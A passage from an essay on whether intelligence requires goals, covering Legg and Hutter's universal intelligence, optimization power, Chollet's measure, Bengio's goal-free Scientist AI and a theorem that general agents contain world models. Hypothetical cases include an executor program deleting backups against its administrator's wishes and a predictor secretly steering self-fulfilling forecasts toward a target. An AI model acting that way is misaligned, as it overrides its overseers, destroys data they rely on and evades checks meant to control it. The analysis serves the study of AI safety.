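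This counts against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all environments using the simplicity weights. No computer can run it, but it has the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine. On another machine, which gives most of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell, AIXI scores close to zero while other policies score almost 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any policy a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Their example is the policy of doing nothing. Such a machine gives a lot of weight to an environment that sends any policy to hell as soon as the policy deviates from the favoured one.

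Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, so the proofs don't show that using one ordinary programming language instead of another would give very different answers about who is intelligent. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One approach was to look for machines that the others can simulate with short programs, but the equations had no solution. Another is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

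A natural machine wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across many environments but reject the weights that favor simple ones. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are likelier than complex ones, and people differ enormously in what they call simple. Simple and complex things coexist in nature, since particles make up galaxies and organic molecules make up mammals. They also point out that some arguments for Occam's razor in machine learning don't assume the truth is simple.

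Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and rules out any option if another is at least as good in all of them and better in at least one. Several options usually remain, and there may be no best one. On the three servers, this rule eliminates a program that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, because the careful program does at least as well on every server and better on one. It doesn't eliminate the script, which beats the careful program on the junk server. Without weights, neither the script nor the careful program is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter could call the weights a marking scheme instead of probabilities, but someone would still have to justify the scheme.

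A more radical objection is that different environments can't share a scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that the weights assume they can. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere, so there is no single ranking. But Oldenburg and colleagues note that if every method that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing.

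The definition is also hard to turn into a test because no program can calculate K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Scores for the four programs

Even with perfect weights, we couldn't use the measure to tell which of the four programs are agents. Any program with a policy has a score, including the script, the forecaster, and a program that prints the digits of pi. Legg and Hutter's sentence refers to "an agent", but their formula applies to anything that turns a history into an output.

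A system's own goals don't appear in the formula either. In their replies to critics, Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and assigns rewards. In humans, this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But an agent in full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum, so they folded the goal system into the environment. That is reasonable for a performance measure, but it leaves out what matters most to the distinction between agents and tools, which is whether a standard guides the system from within or an examiner applies it from outside.

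If the adviser and the executor both output the line "delete the backup folder", an operating system may respond to it in one environment and an administrator in another. The sum includes both kinds of environment. An administrator who always carries out the plan is part of the environment, so the adviser receives the same rewards as an executor that follows the same plan.

Because the executor replans, it scores higher than the adviser in environments with obstacles, unless the person comes back and runs the adviser again. But this is only a difference in score, and two executors could differ by as much if one gave up sooner than the other.

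The forecaster scores low in environments where success depends on acting. Legg and Hutter's remark that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator" applies well here. But the sum also includes environments that reward correct predictions, and others in which a person reads the forecast and acts on it sensibly. The forecaster may do very well in those, and its total could easily be higher than the script's.

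A system with its own agenda will score badly wherever that agenda conflicts with the rewards. The extreme case is an agent that collects as little reward as possible, which Leike and Hutter call "AIXI's twin sister". They point out that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, since inverting the rewards turns one task into the other. AIXI and its twin are equally skilled planners, but they get the highest and lowest possible scores. A top score requires a system to adopt whatever goal the environment sets. This fits a perfectly obedient tool at least as well as it fits an agent in Bruiger's sense, which acts on its own behalf.

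### Goals, or its goals?

In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the goals come from the environment. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg quoted the definition as being about an agent's ability to achieve "its goals". They inferred that an agent with very specialised goals can be superintelligent about those goals without being a general agent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the word "its" is not in the original and that it changes the meaning. If only an agent's own goals count, an agent whose single goal is never to act succeeds almost everywhere, and so would a rock if its goal were to behave like a rock. The actual definition requires a system to achieve many different goals, and the script's success on the junk server doesn't help it on the other two.

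The misquotation would make the definition require that the system has goals. A script without goals would then have no score, so the definition would separate agents from tools, but only by relying on a prior test for having goals. It would also rank the contented rock above most people. The correct wording avoids ranking the rock so high as long as the weights are sensible, but the reference machine that favours doing nothing puts it back near the top.

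The two sides also disagreed about whether to attribute desires to simple machines. Jebari and Lundborg held that a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain value, but has no desire about the temperature of the room. Ngo saw no use in calling this a desire, because the word adds nothing to a description of what the designers built the device to do. Universal intelligence can't settle this, since a thermostat gets the same score whether or not it has desires.

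### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that starts from the system's own preferences. It requires a ranking of possible outcomes and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and expresses the result in bits:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

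Suppose the server has ten folders and a program can keep or delete each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. If the executor reaches the single outcome it scores highest, its optimization power is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If eight outcomes score at least as high as the actual one, its optimization power is log₂ (1,024/8) = 7 bits.

The same result can score very differently under another ranking. Suppose the executor reaches its favourite outcome, which involves deleting the backups, and the administrator considers 1,000 of the 1,024 outcomes at least as good. By the administrator's ranking, the executor has achieved log₂(1,024/1,000), or about 0.03 bits. If the goal is just "100 GB free" and half of all outcomes satisfy it, reaching any of those scores only 1 bit.

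So the measure gives no number until somebody decides what the system prefers, and with enough freedom in that choice, one can make anything look powerful. A coin that lands heads thirty times in a row has a power of 30 bits if we assume it prefers heads. Yudkowsky saw this problem and set two conditions for treating something as an optimizer. Stating what it wants and how powerful it is should make the overall description of its behaviour shorter, and there shouldn't be a better description that doesn't mention wants. "The coin always lands heads" is such a description, so we don't need to assume the coin wants anything.

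These conditions come closer to separating agents from tools than universal intelligence does. We can predict every deletion the script makes from one line of code, and attributing preferences to it adds nothing. The executor's individual steps are harder to predict, especially when folders are locked or other people are moving files around, but we can easily predict that the disk will end up with 100 GB free. Yudkowsky singles out this combination, where an observer can't foresee the intermediate steps but can foresee a narrow final outcome. He adds that the criterion depends on what the observer knows, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains as if they were machinery, without mentioning what people want.

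The number of bits alone doesn't show who or what did the optimizing. Yudkowsky notes that one can call a Toyota Corolla an optimized object, although the car isn't optimizing anything. The script's perfect result on the junk server similarly reflects the programmer's knowledge that large files there were rubbish. A surprising result also isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on the post pointed out that if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance alone would produce it only once in 1,024 tries.

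Yudkowsky also suggests measuring plans instead of outcomes, which would score the adviser and the executor equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, compares outcomes with a default, such as what would happen if the system did nothing. By that standard, the adviser's power depends on whether anyone carries out its plans.

### Competence and intelligence

These measures may capture competence, meaning how much a system gets done, rather than intelligence. A robot that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments, but it is no less intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post when he asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals.

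*playing taboo with intelligence*, an essay that adopts Yudkowsky's view, describes a hypothetical case in which Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The money would make it much easier for the writer to achieve goals in many kinds of environments, but hardly anyone would say it had made the writer more intelligent. To address this, the essay divides optimization power by the resources used. Yudkowsky's short definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also includes efficiency.

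Legg and Hutter reject that solution. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would treat its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent. They think resource limits are either unnecessary in a definition, since every real system has them, or wrong. The rat example seems a good argument against dividing by brain size, but a less convincing one against dividing by money, which isn't part of anybody's thinking.

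Legg and Hutter's formula handles the loss of the legs better than their one-sentence definition does. A policy only outputs symbols, which something else has to turn into steps. If the legs belong to the environment, losing them moves the robot from one environment to another, and the policy's score doesn't change because Υ sums over all environments. The ten billion dollars don't affect the score either if they belong to the environment. Optimization power in its simple form can fall when the robot loses its legs, because it measures outcomes only in the world where the robot has none.

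If the administrator withdraws the executor's permission to delete files on the server, the executor can still search for plans and show them to people, which makes it much like the adviser. It is less competent than before, but its search is just as good. If this permission is all that separates an agent from a tool, the administrator can turn one into the other by changing a setting.

### Goals and observers

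John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Legg and Hutter quote in their survey. The words "computational part" limit intelligence to what a system calculates, such as its searches and predictions, and exclude other things that help it achieve goals, such as legs or a bank account. In a discussion that AIhub published, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the reward-based learning methods behind Legg and Hutter's framework, used almost the same words and said intelligence is simpler than people make it.

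This accounts for competence but not for goals. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, illustrates the difficulty with a thermostat. If intelligence is about achieving goals, we have to know whether the thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Sutton's answer draws on Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system by ascribing goals to it. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if it is more useful to think about its outcomes than its mechanism. Residents do best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring. According to mkschleg's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton still described goals as a matter of the observer's stance in a 2020 paper.

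On this view, whether the script has a goal depends on who is asking. An administrator who can't read code may find it useful to think that the script wants to free 100 GB. Its programmer sees a loop that deletes large files, and has no use for the goal. An observer can test which description predicts better, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. If someone write-protects the largest folder, the administrator will expect the script to look for space elsewhere, and will be wrong. The same expectation about the executor will be right, and even the programmer will find it easier to predict that it will free the space than to predict every step it takes.

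So for a given observer, Sutton's addition can separate the executor from the script, but it doesn't group the adviser with the script. Someone who wants to predict the adviser's next plan could trace its search through thousands of combinations, but it is much easier to ask which plan is cheapest.

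## Can a system be intelligent without goals of its own?

A system can be intelligent without goals of its own if intelligence means predicting well or learning quickly. The forecaster is the best candidate of the four programs, because it predicts outcomes without preferring any of them. It is much less certain that someone could make such a program extremely capable and still keep goals out of it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have a detailed plan for doing so, called Scientist AI.

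### Prediction and learning

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, worked out what an ideal forecaster would calculate. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), much as Legg and Hutter later weighted their environments. The probability of the next observation is then the share of the weight that belongs to programs predicting it:

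P(next is b, given x) = M(xb) ÷ M(x), where M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x is the data so far, xb is the same data followed by b, and the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. (A full treatment also corrects for programs that stop printing.)

Suppose the data are a log of nightly backups, and all six so far have succeeded. Infinitely many programs fit this log, but this example considers only three. "Always succeeds" is 3 bits long, "fails every seventh night" is 6 bits long, and "fails for good from the seventh night" is 7 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/128, so the seventh backup succeeds with probability 16/19, or about 84%. If it fails, that rules out "always succeeds". The chance of success on the eighth night is then 2/3, because "fails every seventh night" has twice the weight of "fails for good from the seventh night".

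Solomonoff also proved that if a program of K bits can describe the process that produces the data, this forecaster's expected squared errors add up to at most K × ln 2 ÷ 2, however long the forecasting goes on. For a process of 1,000 bits, that is about 347. No computer can run the procedure, just as none can run AIXI. But the choice of reference machine matters less here, because it adds only a fixed number of bits to K. With a badly chosen machine, the forecaster makes some extra errors before the data correct it, whereas AIXI may by then have entered a state it can never recover from.

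Hutter built AIXI by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's forecaster. The forecaster alone has neither, but people can still observe how intelligent it is by comparing its forecasts with what happens, so Legg and Hutter's reason for requiring a goal doesn't apply to it.

François Chollet's definition leaves out the system's own goals in a different way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His formula takes a task, a required level of skill and a course of training that gets the system there, and it divides one quantity by the sum of two others:

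- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the training leaves open.
- Priors are how much of the solution the system already contained at the start.
- Experience is how much relevant information the system took in during training.

The formula averages the result over possible courses of training and over tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. Suppose two programs learn to clear an unfamiliar server safely, a task with a difficulty of 0.5. One came with a long list of expendable folders, so its priors are 0.8 and its experience is 0.2, and it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5. The other started with almost nothing, so its priors are 0.1. Its experience is 0.3, and it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25, although both programs now do the job equally well.

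Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that learns and treats the finished skill as its product. But each task determines how it is scored, so a learner with its own goals can get the same score as one without. His definition allows for intelligence without goals, but it can't be used to tell whether a system has them.

### Whose intelligence is it?

As humans evolved, they became more intelligent and more able to choose their own goals, but the two may not increase together in machines. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares intelligence with physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. If strength means the ability to move heavy loads, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together.

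Developers of GPT models, the language models Barak had in mind, spent most of their computing power on training them to continue a sequence when given its beginning. People can phrase a great many problems as a sequence to continue, so a model that gets better at this also gets better at solving problems in general. Barak doesn't see such a model as an agent, but an agent can use it, whether that agent is a person or an AI made from the same model with further training or just a prompt. He therefore thinks many agents with competing aims are more likely than a single dominant one, though he doesn't claim that this would be safer. One reader replied with an official US estimate of 85 forklift deaths a year, which shows that a machine can be dangerous without having a goal.

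The argument depends partly on how developers used their computing power in 2023. They have since expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, so today's models are less clear examples of tools without goals of their own.

An effective agent needs a goal, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and a means of carrying out the plan. These are hard to tell apart inside one person, but different people or programs can supply them. A patient who wants to get well can leave the diagnosis and treatment plan to a doctor, then take the pills at home. Someone who builds a website for a client supplies the planning and the work without having to know why the client wants it. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal.

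| Program | Goal | Awareness | Planning | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | None | File sizes | None | Deletes files |
| Adviser | The score U | File sizes and transfer speeds | Searches for the cheapest plan | Only prints |
| Forecaster | None | Detailed | None | Only answers |
| Executor | The score U | Same as the adviser, plus any obstacles | Same search, repeated when necessary | Carries out the plan |

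Only the executor has all four. The adviser cannot act directly, and it is debatable whether U is its goal. One could describe a planner as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. U is then an input, like the list of files, and the administrator could reverse it without changing the search. But she could do the same to the executor, so being able to replace a system's goal doesn't show that the system has none.

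People can work out how to break into their own house without wanting to break in, so planning for a goal doesn't require having it. But developers may find it hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it some aim that distorts its plans. A planner that never suggests breaking the law is also biased, but this fixed limit is unlikely to make it seek power.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, expect the cognitive work that AI can already do to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. This description compares abilities and doesn't mention goals. At the far end of their scale is Universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, and AIXI is an agent. That doesn't mean every system lower on the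 scale must be an agent, since AIXI itself contains a forecaster that would work without the rewards.

### A goal as a broken symmetry

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to build a highly intelligent system with no goals. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one would prevent most of that risk.

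Bengio and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry, because it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but if someone reversed the sign of its scores, it would try to lose with the same skill. Knowing the rules of chess doesn't determine which outcome to prefer. The choice between a goal and its opposite is arbitrary, so they conclude that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice.

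They illustrate this with classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability q that a folder holds the only copy of something, and this is true of 20% of the folders that look like this one. With log likelihood, a common training score, the classifier earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. On average it earns

0.2 × ln q + 0.8 × ln(1 − q),

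which is highest at q = 0.2, so the data alone determine the answer. If the class "only copy" counts twice, the first term becomes 0.4 × ln q and the best answer rises to 33%. If the other class counts twice, it falls to 11%. An administrator who is afraid of losing data may like the 33%, and one who is short of space may like the 11%, but the evidence supports neither. For Bengio and colleagues, the extra weight is a preference, and plain log likelihood has none.

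This works well for a classifier that can fit its data perfectly. Most can't, and then the training score also affects which errors remain. For instance, log likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. The example also shows that a persistent state needn't be a memory. The doubled weight changes the classifier's parameters, and that change affects every answer even if the classifier keeps no record of earlier questions. Clearing a system's memory therefore won't remove a preference that training has put into its parameters.

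By this standard, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no goals, but instruction training and human feedback typically give it some. Bengio and colleagues don't consider the model safe even before that training. People write with goals in mind, and a model that continues their text may write things that serve those goals, including ones the prompt never mentions. If another program runs its output as commands on a server, the effects are much the same whether the model had the goal or imitated someone who did.

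### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates causal theories and gives each a probability based on how short it is and how well it fits the data. This is close to Solomonoff's method, and Bengio and colleagues admit that the choice of language for the theories is still an important question. The second part, a neural network called an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories.

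Describing how something works often takes much less space than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model can also generate artificial examples for the inference machine to learn from, so the system should need less real data.

Suppose somebody has left a note on a server saying that a second copy of the backups exists. A language model learns to produce sentences like the one in the note. Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote it, and would treat the existence of the copy as one possible explanation. Suppose its world model gives a 70% probability that the copy exists and a 30% probability that the note is out of date, and the main disk has a 5% chance of failing. A system that considered only the likelier theory would find no risk in deleting the backups. Averaging over both theories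 gives a 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% risk of losing the data. The preference comes from the administrator, who sets a limit on that risk. If the limit is 1%, the system can serve as a guardrail, a check on another AI's actions, and block the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to think that the system won't develop goals of its own. The training objective has a single best solution, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, to which any answer is mathematically acceptable, so they want to exclude such questions. The system also starts afresh with every question. A theory that included a hidden goal would be longer, and ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

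The argument about length is good if the agenda is added to the theory, but agents can also follow from a short theory. The laws of physics may be quite short, and they have produced people with agendas. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the worry that, in Solomonoff's method, simple programs might contain agents who try to influence the predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that a probability distribution can include models of malicious agents without being such an agent. If it gave one of these agents a high probability, it would also predict the harm that agent would do.

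A user could still turn the system into an agent by asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. In this loop, even the forecaster would behave much like the executor.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is mainly about how to train the predictor. Bengio and colleagues want it to be "disinterested", with no stake in the effects of its predictions, so training must never reward or select a version of the predictor for the consequences of using it. Developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by checking which had been more accurate in use, for example. They could add their observations to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

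A dangerous predictor could still come about by accident. The paper limits the probability of this with a simple product:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

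Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The example favors their argument, because one mistaken idea about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors at once.

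The evidence for the design is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves empirical testing to future work, and it gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts. The 2025 paper noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for building a world model only on short theories in particular fields.

Bengio's LawZero is developing Scientist AI. The nonprofit started with $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail for existing models, The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports. In 2025, LawZero planned to make the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model. This would be a useful test, but that model would already have learned by imitating people,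 which the full design is supposed to avoid. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, Scientist AI can forecast the patch's effects, but independent verification and operational controls are still necessary.

### Is choosing what to compute already an action?

A forecaster with limited time can't consider every theory, so it has to choose which ones to examine, whether to run a simulation and whether to look something up. These choices have effects. For example, if it saves a 120 GB simulation on the server to predict what a deletion would do, it may fill the disk that the administrator wanted to clear. It also needs a standard for choosing between calculations, and that looks like a goal.

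Bengio and colleagues reply by separating the predictor from the part of the system that acts. The predictor only estimates probabilities, while another program, the scaffold, uses explicit rules that people can inspect to choose what to look up. A look-up is allowed only if it reduces the error on the current question. If part of the scaffold learns which look-ups to make, its success must be measured by improvement in the predictor's score on its training objective, never by an effect on the world.

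A system that tried to keep its predictions accurate in the long run might make the world more predictable, perhaps by locking everyone out of the server. A system that minimises its error on a fixed set of data gains nothing by doing that, which is a good answer to the most worrying version of the objection. But this second system still prefers some calculations to others, so "no goals" has to mean no goals about the world outside the computation. That boundary is hard to maintain when calculations use disks and networks that other people need.

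The system as a whole also acts, because it includes the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues accept this and leave the design of agents that use tools to later work. Companies may still prefer such agents for commercial reasons.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose the forecaster publishes a probability q that the server will run out of space this week. Users delete files when they see a high number, so the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 90% would be wrong because it would reduce the probability to 18%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecaster affects what people do, but it can't choose that effect and still be accurate.

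Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. If the forecaster announces that most of the staff will stop using the server by summer, they may all leave because nobody wants to be the last one on it. If it announces that nearly everyone will stay, they may stay. The two forecasts would be equally accurate, so whatever determines which one the forecaster announces also determines what happens to the server. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2025 that even a purely predictive AI could end up choosing which self-fulfilling prediction comes true.

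One of their remedies was to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. That avoids the problem, but the administrator wants to know what will happen when people do read it. They also suggested having a second copy of the system check whether publishing the forecast would cause harm.

The 2026 paper treats publication as an intervention. For each number the scaffold might publish, the predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold published it, and each of these questions has one best answer. The scaffold then chooses among the numbers that would come true, using a stated criterion such as the lowest risk of harm. If none would come true, it can publish one with close to the smallest possible error.

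An example in the paper shows how a predictor could steer outcomes and what would prevent it. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor publishes a probability of "up" between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor with a secret target of +5 could publish 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If the predictor publishes 3/4 at −3, it has to publish 1/4 at +3, but steering towards +5 requires 3/4 at both. The condition doesn't prevent a predictor from steering the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They apply the condition only to the training process, since a predictor will almost certainly violate it at the start of training.

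Even if a predictor has no preference between two self-fulfilling forecasts, the scaffold still needs one. Having the preference in the scaffold makes it easier to inspect, but the staff deal with the complete system, which still has goals.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that present AI has agency without intelligence, which is the reverse of what Bengio wants to build. In a 2023 paper on ChatGPT and similar models, he argued that engineers have made it possible for systems to act successfully without understanding. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he defined an agent as a system that interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. A system doesn't need a mind to meet this definition. The script isn't an agent because it can't change its rules, but an executor that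 learns from failed attempts probably is.

Floridi and Bengio disagree less than they seem to, because they use "intelligence" differently. Bengio and colleagues mean knowledge and reasoning, and a language model has a good deal of both. Floridi means something closer to understanding. They could agree about everything the executor does to the disk and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

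One reply to Floridi is that this sort of agency exists only in collaboration with people. People wrote the text that the model learned from, and they choose its tasks, give it access to their files and interpret the results. They also adapt the environment to the machine, as Floridi emphasises. A dishwasher, for example, works because somebody built a closed box around the dishes. On this view, agency belongs to the person and the machine together, like strength in Barak's example.

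This reply is convincing for a chatbot whose user judges every answer. But depending on other people doesn't rule out agency, since a surgeon is an agent even though she needs a hospital and somebody had to train her. The reply also conflates where a goal came from with what is pursuing it now. If the administrator types her command and goes home, the executor may later run into a write-protected folder and find another way to free the space without anyone collaborating with it.

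## Can a capable system fail to understand the wider effects of what it does?

A capable system can predict how its actions will affect other people and still give those effects no weight. Failing to predict them is harder, at least for a system that succeeds at many different long tasks, because such success requires information about how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this requirement for simple environments. It shows that anyone who can give such a system enough different goals can reconstruct a world model from its choices.

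Their result goes against a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by perceiving and reacting, without representing its surroundings.

### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, an environment consists of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and a world model is an approximate list of these probabilities. The theorem requires that the probabilities never change, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the system always sees the complete state, and that it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

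The simplest goal is a state that the system should reach now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues chain such goals into sequences and combine the sequences into either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and alert them. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The system is a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

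P(the system reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy reaches it)

This regret bound limits how far the system can fall short of the best possible performance. If the best policy reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the system must reach it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the system works inside or how it learned. The goals come from outside, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so the theorem applies as much to a tool that follows instructions as to an agent with goals of its own.

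### Reading a world model off a system's choices

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a transfer to the second disk fails, and her version of the executor accepts any goal she types. She tells it to run the transfer 20 times and end up with either at most r failures or more than r. Its first command has to show which of the two outcomes it is aiming for.

If each transfer fails with probability 30%, the chance of more than 5 failures is 58%, so with r = 5 a perfect executor chooses "more than 5". With r = 6 it switches, because the chance of at most 6 failures is 61%. The observer sees only this switch, but she can infer from it that the failure rate is between about 28% and 33%. With 200 transfers, the executor switches at r = 60, and the range narrows to between 29.8% and 30.3%.

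An imperfect executor may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.3, it can go for "at most 5", because 42% is still more than 0.7 × 58%. It can't go for "at most 4", which has a chance of only 24%. The regret bound therefore limits how misleading the switch can be. By repeating the procedure for other states and actions, the observer can reconstruct the whole list of transition probabilities, with errors of at most

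|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 7 percentage points. If the goals are a hundred times as deep, the limit falls to about 0.7 points. A system with δ = 0.9 may fail far more often, but it has the same 7-point limit if it manages goals of depth 901. When a system is nearly perfect and its goals are very deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n, as in the example with the transfers.

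Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their systems learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them handle deeper goals. Every system failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The reconstructed probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth.

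The theorem doesn't cover systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such a system has to pick the action most likely to produce the target state in the next step, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. If deleting a folder is more likely to free the space at once than compressing it, deleting is the right choice whether it works 99% of the time or 60%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't work out useful limits on the transition probabilities even from a perfect one-step system. A program like the script can therefore do its job without a world model.

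According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator theorem" that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, anything able to control a system has a deterministic policy. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that such a controller must be a model of the system. But a deterministic policy could take the same action in every state, and a policy like that wouldn't model the system.

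### Effects that the theorem leaves out

To learn what the executor's policy reveals about restores, the observer has to give the executor goals that involve restores. If the executor is competent only at goals about disk space, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has learned anything about restores, let alone about lawsuits or upset colleagues. This fits the way researchers use the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that a world model needn't capture every aspect of the environment.

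The theorem also doesn't cover the deletion of the backups, because it requires a way back from every state. Once the only copy of the data is gone, no sequence of commands can restore it to the server. The proof uses goals that repeat the same action many times from the same state, which is impossible when the action is deleting the only copy.

Rare disasters are also a problem. Suppose a command has a 0.1% chance of wiping the disk. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times that probability. A system that treats the command as perfectly safe could therefore satisfy the regret bound.

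The system also doesn't have to know what causes what within a single step. Suppose a warning light comes on in the same step that the backup service stops. The transition probabilities may be the same whether the stopped service switched on the light or a fault in the light stopped the service. The system needs to know which caused the other only if somebody rewires the server. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt showed that a system able to adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model.

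*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) eases some of the limits the theorem had in 2025 by extending it to environments that the system observes only partly and to less general agents. But the original proof shows only that the information is in the policy. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether the system uses the information to plan, or what the system knows in any deeper sense. Even a very capable system could therefore fail like Dennett's robot R1, which had the facts about the bomb but didn't put them together.

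### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Suppose the executor has the forecaster's world model, combines all the facts and still scores plans by U = F − t. It tells the administrator that it is about to delete the backups, and she replies that this isn't what she meant. If it deletes them anyway, is it unintelligent?

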